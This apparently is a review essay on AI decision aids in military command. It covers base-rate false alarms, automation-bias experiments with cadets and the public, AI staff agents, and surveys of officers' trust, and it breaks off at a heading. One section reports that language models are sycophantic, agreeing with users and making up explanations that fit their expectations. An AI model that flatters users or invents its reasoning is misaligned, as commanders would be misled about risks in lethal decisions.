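Arguments about what machines can contribute to command begin with scope, meaning what a system is for and whether anyone has tested it for that. A detector tested only in the desert is out of scope in a wet forest. Language models are hard to limit to tested uses. Some early demonstrations presented them as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a drone. A soldier who gets good answers on one of these tasks will naturally try the next. No aid can fully predict an enemy's next move, just as a thousand tosses of a fair coin don't reveal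 the next one.

Gaps and imbalances in battlefield data limit what machines can contribute to command. Units with poor communications go missing from the data, while one busy sensor can fill them with reports from a single area. Enemies hide their rarest and most valuable equipment, so the equipment that is most important to recognize has the fewest training examples.

The third check concerns how people and organisations use the output. One danger is automation bias, which experimenters have measured. Another is that headquarters cut staff or time because the software is fast. The wording of the output also matters, because "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" sounds like knowledge of the future. Probasco and colleagues prefer to say that unrest followed in 90 per cent of the past cases with the same indicators, because a reader can then ask how many cases there were and whether this one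 resembles them.

### Why an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms

A percentage can mislead even when it is carefully worded and comes from a fair test. Suppose a division is searching a district for hidden missile launchers. Software cuts the drone pictures into 10,000 tiles, 20 of which show a launcher. The detector flags 95 per cent of the tiles with a launcher and 5 per cent of those without.

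| | Launcher | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 499 | 518 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,481 | 9,482 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The detector is right about 95 per cent of the tiles, as its maker would say. But only 19 of its 518 alarms are real, which is 3.7 per cent. The cause is the base rate, the share of tiles that contain a launcher at all. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of launchers the detector finds and *f* the share of empty tiles it wrongly flags, then

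share of alarms that are real = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *b* is 0.002. In a test set where half the pictures showed launchers, *b* would be 0.5 and 95 per cent of the alarms would be real. A buyer who saw only that test would expect far too much of the system in the field. Cutting *f* from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would leave about 10 false alarms beside the 19 real ones. Decoys would raise *f* again, since the enemy builds them to look like launchers.

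Even the original detector is useful. At a minute per tile, an analyst would need about 167 hours to check every tile but less than nine to check only the alarms, and would miss one launcher by doing so. The danger comes when someone skips that check and treats the alarms as a list of targets.

### Advice that agrees with the person asking

Language models also tend to agree with their users, a weakness that researchers call sycophancy and that detectors lack. One cause is that developers train the models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often like answers that match their own views. A commander who types that the northern crossing is surely a feint may get a fluent argument that it is, even if the model would have argued just as fluently for a real attack had the commander typed the opposite.

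The closest evidence on sycophancy concerns models' explanations of their answers. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which models made up reasons that fitted the user's expectations and did not reflect how the model had reached its answer, and other work showing that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. None of this research measured sycophancy in a command post, but it suggests that asking a model to explain itself is a poor check, because the explanation, like the advice, may be fitted to what the user expects.

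Human staffs flatter commanders too, partly because junior officers worry about their careers. But a staff has several members, and one of them may object without being asked. A commander who replaces most of them with a model loses those objections unless she asks it for the case against her own view.

### The case for giving software more of the work

These criticisms mostly take human judgement as the standard, but that standard is not very high, so an aid can make many mistakes and still improve on it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident".

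Some philosophers make a modest case, based on weaknesses in human judgment, for using AI aids when deciding whether to use force at all. Senior officers advise political leaders on what is possible and what would probably follow, and they rely heavily on intuition. Intuition improves with frequent practice and clear feedback, but officers get little of either in starting wars. An aid that offered realistic practice, or flagged when an adviser was arguing from one vivid past case, could improve the advice without making any decisions itself. This argument shows only possible benefits, which governments would have to weigh against over-trust and the gradual loss of skill.

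A bolder proposal is to shrink headquarters staffs by giving some of their work to AI agents. In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that headquarters still follow a design some 200 years old and have grown too large to coordinate. Coordination does get harder as staffs grow, because a staff of 10 contains 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other and a staff of 50 contains 1,225. If AI agents merged the intelligence, checked supplies and drafted options, a few well-trained officers could plan faster. Small, dispersed teams would also be harder to destroy than one big headquarters.

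Jensen and Strohmeyer describe three staff designs. In the Networked Staff, each section, such as intelligence or logistics, keeps a few officers and gains its own agent. In the Relational Staff, clusters of agents each produce a whole plan, and a commander chooses among the plans. She could give a cluster her own treatise on how to fight. That cluster seems likely to repeat her opinions, but she could have another cluster challenge its plan. In the Adaptive Staff, which they prefer, a small team works with a planning agent while other agents keep correcting the plan as supplies, readiness and the enemy change.

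*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* offers thin evidence for this preference. Jensen and Strohmeyer asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude how each design would fare against a Chinese blockade, missile strikes and a landing, and all three rated the Adaptive Staff best. Three workshops of about ten officers each discussed the answers. The report calls its results "only illustrative", yet its key findings include the claim that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than large ones. Language models' answers about imaginary staffs can't establish that. The report discloses that the Pentagon's AI office supported the work and that Strohmeyer is a director at Scale AI.

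Goldfarb and Lindsay expect nearly the opposite. They think AI will increase the need for skilled people, because someone has to coordinate the faster units, check the data and keep repairing the systems. Both forecasts could come true if armies need fewer officers to draft plans and more technicians to maintain the software, perhaps far from the command post. Total staff work would fall only if AI saved more hours in drafting than it added in checking and repair. Jensen and Strohmeyer also admit that officers learn much about a battle from the pain of planning it, and a count of hours would not include the loss of that learning.

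Another argument for decision aids is that they could support mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving them to decide how. Extra information improves a decision up to a point and then makes it worse, so Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want AI to turn large volumes of reports and video into structured data and pass each level of command only what it needs. A platoon leader would get an analysis of the ground ahead, and a brigade staff would get refined options. With less to read and fewer reports to write, junior leaders could use their initiative. Matei and Reed concede that the same systems let generals watch every platoon and may tempt them to interfere.

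Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* describes another route to centralisation. If commanders at every level rely on AI, authority may shift to an imperfect model they all share. CSIS's *Building a Brain of the Army Through Professional Military Education* proposes something close to this, a single "brain of the Army" for every level from the squad up. If four company commanders each misread a situation one time in ten, independently, all four will be wrong together once in 10,000 times. If they all follow one model with the same error rate, that rises to one time in ten.

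An article in War on the Rocks goes furthest, arguing that advanced AI should shape command decisions at the operational and strategic levels even though people will often be unable to understand its most decisive recommendations. People accept strange moves from a chess program because it has won thousands of games, but no aid will have a comparable record in war. *Fighting with Data*, a U.S. Army War College monograph, questions whether past performance is a sufficient test and proposes asking whether a system fits its surroundings well enough to produce useful understanding. A system whose plans nobody understands would be unlikely to pass that test. Such plans would also undermine mission command, because subordinates can't improvise towards a purpose that no one can explain to them.

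### One word for many systems

Both camps often write about "AI" as if it were one thing. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) goes through military systems type by type and shows that a criticism of one may not apply to another. Hunter and Bowen's argument about command decisions has little bearing on software that counts shells. Even a single product can contain several types of system. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines image recognition, text analysis, alerts based on rules that users write, and a box where users can type questions in plain English. The alerts can't be sycophantic, but a badly chosen rule can still flood an analyst with false alarms.

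One system's success doesn't show that others will succeed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, an American targeting aid, did work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. They argue that gains on this scale are also possible in supplying artillery with ammunition and in the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions. But sensors, weapons and networks also changed over those 19 years, so software alone doesn't explain the gain even in targeting. The tools for ammunition supply and air planning don't exist yet.

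Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine each process in detail and find that the main obstacle is access to data rather than writing the software. Much of the data a resupply aid would need is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units designed. Goldfarb and Lindsay cite logistics as an example of work that suits machines because its goals are clear and its data plentiful. A resupply aid that can't read those files lacks the data, and may send shells to the wrong battery without signaling any uncertainty.

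## Experiments on whether people follow machine advice

An officer can stop a resupply aid from sending shells to the wrong battery, but only if she notices the mistake. Experimenters usually measure how often people notice such mistakes by having a participant answer a question, showing her a machine's answer, and letting her change her own. Because the experimenters know the right answer and control the machine's, they can count how often participants accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Most participants have been civilians, and most tasks involve identifying something or picking from a short list rather than drawing up a plan.

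### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest of these experiments in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Polling firms ran it in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aeroplanes in pictures belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using a guide to the features that distinguished them. They first did five practice rounds with feedback. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

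In most test rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and the participant could change their answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the participant read either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomized all of this, including whether the advice was right, so the advice was right only about half the time, which the participants could not know.

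People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn compared switching after AI advice with an index of how much each person knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. In their statistical model, the switching rate is 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaks at 25 per cent and falls to 16 per cent at the top. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. In their view, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little trust it too much, and only people who know it well have a balanced view of it.

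The curve is weaker evidence for that than it looks. It counts every change of answer, including corrections of mistakes, so 25 per cent is not a rate of automation bias. The falling part also describes few people. The paper's coefficients put the fitted curve's peak at an index of about 0.42, but three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31. The 16 per cent appears to belong to a score of 1, and nobody scored above 0.86. The raw averages do peak earlier, near the middle of the sample, which suits the theory better. A less prominent result is more persuasive. Among people who had done badly when practising, Horowitz and Kahn looked at switches between right and wrong answers. The share that were corrections rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as knowledge of AI increased.

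It is also unclear how much switching would have been too much. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, when guessing would give 2.5. Suppose a person is right with probability *p* and an adviser, independently, with probability *q*. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that the adviser is right is

*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)].

The average participant's accuracy, *p*, is 0.53. If she supposes that a well-tested AI is right 80 per cent of the time, she should expect it to be right in 78 per cent of their disagreements. But the AI's real accuracy, *q*, was about 0.5, so it would be right in only 47 per cent of them. Switching to the AI's answer would have been reasonable given what she supposed, but she would have gained nothing by it. The experiment therefore measures how far people defer to an adviser they know only from a description, not whether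 they would keep deferring after watching it fail.

### Cadets at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course marks. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

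Each round was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions. Eight of them varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human, whether it had been tested, and whether its advice was right. The ninth had no advice. The main results use only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, because participants could still check those answers against the guide.

| Result | Cadets | Public | Rounds counted |
|---|---|---|---|
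| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easy rounds with AI advice |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% | Only easy rounds in which the AI was wrong |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easy rounds with AI advice |

The first two rows describe the same kind of mistake. Kahn and colleagues got 3.9 per cent by dividing the cadets' 20 errors by all 516 rounds, but the AI was right in about half of those rounds, so nobody could make the error in them. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles both rates. The adjusted figures come from a statistical model of 870 such rounds that allows for age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The uncertainty ranges are 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public.

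These rates still include cases in which the participant was already wrong and the AI agreed, so they do not measure how often wrong advice overturned a right answer. During practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If they did as well in the easy test rounds, wrong advice would have contradicted a right answer about 200 times among the cadets and 415 times among the public. The cadets would then have given way in roughly 10 per cent of those cases and the public in 35 per cent. These are rough estimates because the test rounds were harder than the practice, but they suggest that the gap between the groups is wider than the published figures show.

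The aversion figures have a more serious problem, which matters because rejecting correct advice can do great harm. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the USS Vincennes, who overrode correct information before shooting down an airliner in 1988. The researchers write that they kept only the rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the counts don't fit that. Multiplying 236 cadets by five easy rounds and by the four-ninths that had AI advice gives 524, close to the 516 they analysed, so they almost certainly did not remove the rounds in which the two agreed. "Aversion" then covers every case in which the AI was right and the participant did not change their answer, including those in which a cadet answered "enemy", saw that the AI gave the same answer, and sensibly kept her own.

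Most of the cadets' 229 "rejections" must be of that kind. The AI was right in about 258 of their rounds, and at their practice accuracy the cadets would have needed correcting in only about 60 of those. By the same rough estimate, the cadets refused about half of the corrections they needed, and the public refused about four-fifths. Kahn and colleagues' counts can't support their conclusions that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms and that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both. The cadets may well have also been better than the public at accepting correct advice.

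The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public is solid, but the reason is hard to establish. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI probably helped, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their model only partly supports this explanation, because neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes to it had a detectable effect on following wrong advice. Other differences between the samples could also explain the result. West Point selects its students, the cadets were 72 per cent male against 43 per cent of the public sample, and the public came from nine countries. The cadets were also tested three years later, in 2025, when students had had far more chances to catch a chatbot making things up. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aeroplane is the same task in either year, but people's experience with AI had changed. Training half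 the cadets, chosen at random, and then testing all of them would separate these explanations.

Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and the volunteers may have been the more diligent ones. They completed the survey alone, in a median of 12 minutes, without physical danger or a senior officer waiting for an answer. The design also captures only errors of commission. Participants could not revise their answers in the rounds without advice, so the experiment can't show whether cadets stop looking for danger when the software gives no warning.

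### When people cannot check the answer

People followed the machine's advice far more often in an experiment that gave them no way to check it. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated drone strikes for 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of possible targets for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had. A robot then gave its opinion, which disagreed with the participant's in half the rounds, chosen at random. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

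When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. In the laboratory, 72.1 per cent of first answers were right, but only 53.8 per cent of final answers were right after a disagreement. Online, the corresponding figures were 65.0 and 41.3 per cent. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the participants had read a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

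Participants tended to defer when they were less sure of their own answers. In the laboratory, those who deferred had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not. Listening to a second opinion when unsure is a good habit, but it failed here because the advice was random and participants got no feedback on how they were doing. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military targeting and that soldiers might behave differently.

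A West Point cadet who doubted the AI could look at the wing and tail again, while the drone participants had only a fading memory. A commander trying to judge whether a river crossing is a feint is closer to the position of the drone participants, because she also has no guide to compare it with.

Choosing a weapon under time pressure falls in between, because the operator can check some of the facts. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, studied this task while helping to design a control screen for the Tactical Tomahawk, a U.S. Navy cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. When a new target appears, the operator must choose which airborne missile to send. Sixty-four engineering students did this on paper, once with and once without small circles showing an algorithm's ranking of the three possible missiles. For half of the students,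 an intelligence report that the algorithm could not take into account made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice.

The circles made the students significantly faster, whether the ranking was right or wrong. They did not make the students detectably more accurate overall, and errors increased when the ranking was wrong. The evidence for automation bias is weaker, since each student solved only one problem with the aid, and the problem with the extra intelligence may have been harder. Cummings and Guerlain thought the risk serious enough to drop the ranking from their next prototype. The software would still rule out missiles that lacked the fuel or the right warhead, and the operator would choose among the rest. With 128 missiles in the air, doing the whole search herself would overwhelm her.

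In *Effects of Time Pressure* (2009), Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues had participants match missiles to missions and tightened the time limits towards the end. Participants used the automation more often under pressure, but their way of solving the problem did not change significantly, so more use of an aid does not prove that its user has stopped thinking.

Decision aids can help with this kind of work. *Impacts of decision support systems on cognition and performance* (2024) describes two experiments on planning routes for gathering intelligence. In the first, people compared pairs of routes for two trucks. Those who used the aid relied more on rules of thumb, which led them to better routes. In the second, people picked the routes one at a time, and the aid directly improved their decisions and lowered their workload. A planner who leaves the arithmetic to software may need only a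 simple rule for the rest, even though mental short cuts are generally seen as a problem in the literature on automation bias.

An aid can also do harm without giving wrong advice. *Supporting dynamic change detection* describes a simulated naval task in which people judged which aircraft were hostile and defended their ship. One group had an extra tool for noticing changes on the screen. That group let through significantly more hits on its ship, a difference of 0.77 standard deviations, and was not significantly better at classifying the aircraft. It also reported a higher workload, probably because the tool was one more thing to watch. A test that scored only the tool's output would not have shown these effects.

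### Why better aids get less checking

In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants never learned how good the advice was. Soldiers who use an aid every day will form a view of it, and they will check it less if its record is good. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. Software weighed travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, then recommended one of the vehicles. The recommendation was right 65 per cent of the time for some participants and 90 per cent for others, and everyone saw after each mission whether it had been right.

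People using the better software decided faster and more accurately, but they were also more likely to accept its rare mistakes. People using the worse software rejected more of its good advice. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made more errors of automation bias with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. This is understandable, because checking takes time and usually finds no error when an aid is right nine times in ten.

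It would be a mistake to conclude that worse aids are safer. Take two invented aids that each advise a staff on 100 cases:

| | Aid right 65 times | Aid right 90 times |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 35 | 7 of 10 |
| Right advice refused | 10 of 65 | 1 of 90 |
| Total errors | 20 | 8 |

The staff with the better aid accepts 70 per cent of the wrong advice it gets, against 29 per cent for the other staff, and still makes fewer than half as many errors. But if enemy decoys suddenly reduce the better aid's accuracy to 60 per cent, a staff that keeps its old habits will accept 28 of the 40 wrong recommendations in every 100. Experiments with a fixed error rate can't show how quickly people would notice such a drop.

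### People and software together

People and AI working together did significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The study pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its average result falls short of what defenders of human-machine teams hope for, that the pair will do better than either partner.

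That standard is demanding. Suppose an officer alone is right 75 times in 100, an aid alone 90 times, and the officer with the aid 85 times. The team fails by this measure because it does worse than the aid alone, although the officer has gained ten right answers. That gain matters most to an army that has already decided, for legal or moral reasons, that a person must make the decision. If an army keeps the officer there to catch the aid's mistakes, the five right answers lost matter more, because on balance she is adding mistakes.

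According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the three work, combinations of people and AI are most likely to succeed in tasks where people outperform the AI and in tasks that involve creating content. The first finding makes sense because someone who is better at the task can more easily tell when the aid is wrong. The second suggests that a military staff could benefit from drafting plans with AI even if AI advice on which plan to choose didn't help, though planning a battle is very different from most of the tasks in these experiments.

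The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them can have tested anything like a current language model. Stronger models will outperform people at more tasks, and if the pattern in the older studies holds, a human partner will raise accuracy in fewer cases. But an officer can question a language model about its answer, which she could not do with most earlier classifiers. New experiments are needed to show which of these matters more.

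Some later work is more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. The gain came from pooling several diagnoses rather than from one person accepting or refusing one machine's advice. A headquarters could borrow the method by having its intelligence officers write down their estimates before they see the aid's. This would help less if the officers and the aid all relied on the same drone video of the north ford, since they would then tend to make the same mistake.

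### What changed people's behaviour

Training is the most popular remedy but has the least experimental evidence behind it. The West Point gap of about ten percentage points is the largest difference found, but nobody assigned the training at random. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand their systems. It also compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among pilots, who are highly trained. A misleading display is therefore likely to cause problems even for well-trained officers.

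In the nine-country experiment, telling members of the public that the AI had undergone extensive testing raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, and it made little difference to people who already distrusted AI. The cadets responded more strongly, switching nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for an untested one. (The ratio is more reliable than the levels, because Kahn and colleagues give the cadets' overall switching rate as 6.5 per cent in their text and 14 per cent in a table.) Kahn and colleagues take this sensitivity as a sign of good calibration, but the label was no guide to accuracy in the experiment, since the advice was right about half the time either way. Officers who pay attention to test results will do well when those results are reported honestly, but they will be easier to mislead when a supplier oversells its product.

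Gegoff and colleagues showed some participants how the software had arrived at its scores, including which hazards it had counted, so that they could spot any it had missed. These participants decided faster and more accurately, with less effort. The explanations removed the extra refusals of good advice that came with the 65 per cent software, but not the extra acceptance of bad advice that came with the 90 per cent software. People who have stopped checking an aid probably don't read its explanations.

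In the online drone experiment, making the machine less human slightly reduced how often people changed their answers when it disagreed with them. They reversed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with a talking, gesturing humanoid, and in 65.1 per cent with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box.

The remedy with the best theoretical case is to make people think for themselves before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which such "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overtrust in AI among people planning healthy meals. For lethal decisions, they propose trying both a period of deliberation before the advice appears and advice that appears only on request. They tested neither, so the size of any benefit in military work is unknown.

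Their own experiment is a reason for modest expectations. Like the two aircraft studies, it made every participant commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. Without a comparison group that saw the advice first, it is unclear how much this helped, but most people in the drone task still reversed their answers when the robot disagreed. Command-post software usually offers even less protection, because it shows officers the ranked list before they have formed an opinion.

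Switching off a faulty aid may not immediately end its influence. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had classified items with help from a biased AI kept making its characteristic errors after the help stopped, and extended those errors to ambiguous items. They seemed to have adopted the machine's rule as their own. A unit that has trained for months with a poor detector might therefore need practice on cases with known answers before it could rely on its own judgment again.

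## Surveys of officers' trust in military AI

Few of the people in those experiments were serving officers. Surveys have reached more officers, and they let researchers ask about systems that no army owns yet. But what officers say about AI in a survey may differ from what they do when an aid gives them a recommendation under time pressure.

### How a conjoint experiment works

If a researcher asks officers only whether they trust military AI, the answers are hard to interpret, because one officer may be thinking of a drone and another of a chatbot. A conjoint experiment, a method common in market research, avoids this problem by describing the system. The researcher lists features, such as how accurate the system is and who controls it, and a computer randomly picks a value for each. In many such experiments, respondents choose between two descriptions, while in others they rate one at a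 time.

Because the values are random, the systems described as very accurate have, on average, the same mix of other features as the less accurate ones. The effect of accuracy is then a simple subtraction:

effect of a feature = average rating with it − average rating with the alternative.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used the rating version with officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American armed forces draw their generals and admirals from officers like these. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that U.S. Army forces use in a large war against an equally strong opponent. The descriptions varied in nine features, and the officers rated their trust from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's earlier Modern War Institute article on the same survey,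 reports nearly 100 officers and over 800 ratings. The officers were a convenience sample, so they do not represent the American military as a whole.

### What made senior officers trust a system more

Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is neutral. Systems with the highest precision averaged 0.70 and those with the lowest averaged 0.59, so the effect of precision was 0.11. The last column below gives the effects in steps on the original five-point scale.

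| Feature | Change | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In steps on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 to the highest number | −0.31 | −1.2 |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| Control | From shared between human and machine to fully autonomous | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Regulation | From none to international | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Purpose | From strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.07 | +0.3 |
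| Contribution to the mission | From medium to high | +0.05 | +0.2 |

It made no detectable difference whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space, or which other countries had adopted it.

Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect, but the officers learned the number of deaths before they gave their rating. They were therefore partly judging the result, which a commander doesn't know when deciding whether to rely on an aid. One officer would accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers, which is a view about what is permissible in war and has little to do with whether the system works.

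The effect of regulation also suggests that officers considered more than performance. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because it seems likely to perform reliably. Yet the descriptions already stated each system's precision, and international regulation still raised trust almost as much as the best precision did. Officers may have been considering whether using the system would be lawful and who would be blamed for a mistake. Trust was lower without any regulation, but the average ratings under international and American regulation were 0.67 and 0.66, a difference too small to justify the particular weight Lushenko puts on international regulation.

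The officers preferred shared control to either full autonomy or fully manual operation. They were especially wary of full autonomy in strikes. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI was a big part of the future.

Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, but their average ratings suggest mild trust. Most of the averages he reports are between 0.58 and 0.70, which is above neutral. Only the systems that killed the most civilians averaged below neutral, at 0.47.

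The study is also less about command than its title suggests. Lushenko presents it as evidence on strategic decisions, but the officers read about a new technology that an army uses in a war, a description broad enough to cover an armed drone or a radio relay. They did not rate software that ranks courses of action. He argues that their attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, and suggests that researchers who doubt this repeat the survey with explicitly strategic scenarios. The survey could also be repeated with a scenario in which a brigade staff uses a planning aid.

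### Supporting a technology without trusting it

People sometimes favour using a technology that they say they don't trust. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) found this pattern in *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, a survey of 1,008 American adults about AI in armed drones, surgery, policing, cars and social media. The gap between support and trust was clearest for police surveillance. People supported technologies they didn't trust partly because they feared missing out on something others were using, expected later versions to be more trustworthy, thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and hoped for gains in efficiency.

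*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports a similar gap among officers at the two war colleges. Lushenko randomly assigned them to five groups. Four read about an AI technology used for either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight, and the fifth read a baseline description without these details. Compared with the baseline, trust in strategic AI was 18.8 per cent lower under machine oversight and 10.5 per cent lower under human oversight. The officers most supported tactical AI under machine oversight, although they trusted it significantly less than they supported it. Lushenko calls this arrangement "minotaur warfare", after the monster with a bull's head and a man's body, because the machine makes the decisions and soldiers carry them out.

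Such answers are consistent, because support concerns whether an army should have a system, while trust concerns whether the system will do what people expect. An engineer whose soldiers now search with metal rods might well support buying a detector that misses a third of all mines, but she would be foolish to trust it to clear a road.

In *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, a U.S. Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko argues that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because their leaders describe AI as game-changing. His survey can't establish whether officers were weighing costs and benefits or repeating the official line. The difference matters because officers who keep their doubts to themselves don't warn buyers that a system may be oversold.

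Evidence is mixed on whether the fear of missing out makes officers trust AI more. In the survey with five groups, officers who believed that other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to follow tended to trust AI more. But in the conjoint experiment, reading that China or Russia had adopted a system did not change officers' trust in it. The conjoint result is stronger evidence about cause and effect because the computer assigned that information at random. The link in the other survey could arise because officers who are keen on AI both trust it and believe the United States must follow other countries.

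### Cadets and their future commanders

In November 2023 Lushenko gave the conjoint survey to nearly 500 cadets of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students to become officers. He reported for Modern War Institute that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly when those systems contributed most to the mission.

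*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), by Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines the common assumption that junior personnel will readily trust AI. In the podcast, Lushenko summed up their research as showing that cadets "can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare" about as much as they already trust AI for strategic decisions. Supporting the claim about training would take an experiment in which some cadets receive the training and others don't, not just a survey of attitudes.

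More trust is also a doubtful aim. Adam Henschke, another philosopher on the podcast, distinguishes whether people trust a system from whether it deserves their trust. Sparrow warns against deferring to young people just because they grew up with computers. Long familiarity may have taught them what the technology does well, or stopped them noticing its faults.

The gap between cadets and senior officers has several possible causes. The senior officers are older and more educated, and many have been in combat, where they may have seen equipment fail. Education may independently reduce trust, since the more educated officers in Lushenko's other survey trusted AI less. Among the war college officers, rank made only a limited difference to trust.

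Experience may matter more for catching mistakes than for how much trust an officer reports. Lushenko described a classroom exercise at a war college in which one group of students planned without AI, another used it to look for things they had missed, and a third used it from the start. He concluded that officers need their own expertise to recognise when the AI's output is nonsense, but he gave no scores for the three groups.

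### Finnish officers and an AI-made picture of the battlefield

A Finnish survey published in 2026 deals more closely with the work of a command post. Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 134 officers on Finland's general staff course between 2023 and 2025, 69 per cent of those invited. The officers had typically served for ten to fifteen years. One question was whether they could rely directly on an AI-generated common operational picture, the shared map of a battle.

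Many officers said they could trust a picture of the situation compiled by AI if the system had passed enough tests, proved reliable in practice and worked in a way they could understand. Some thought that AI would make fewer mistakes than a single person when combining large amounts of data. Others did not yet trust such a picture but expected to in future. Many still wanted a person to interpret the picture.

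The officers were more reluctant to let AI run a limited operation and give orders to soldiers. Many objected that a person must be responsible for decisions about lethal force. A few thought exceptions might be acceptable, such as orders with practically no alternative or orders that go only to other machines.

Opinion seems to have shifted over the period. In autumn 2025, most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that restrictions would give an adversary the advantage. But different officers take the course each year, so the change may partly reflect who was in the class. Officers were also told to assume that there was no legal obstacle and that other NATO members had approved a similar system, which removed two likely objections. Since all the officers answered the same questions, the survey shows which assurances they want but not how much each one matters,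 which a conjoint experiment would measure.

There is less evidence from other countries. Lushenko cites research on senior British officers to suggest that his findings apply beyond the United States, but that study, judging by its title, is about human augmentation. Australian researchers surveyed cadets in 2019 about autonomous weapons, which raise different questions from a planning aid.

### What American leaders said in 2026

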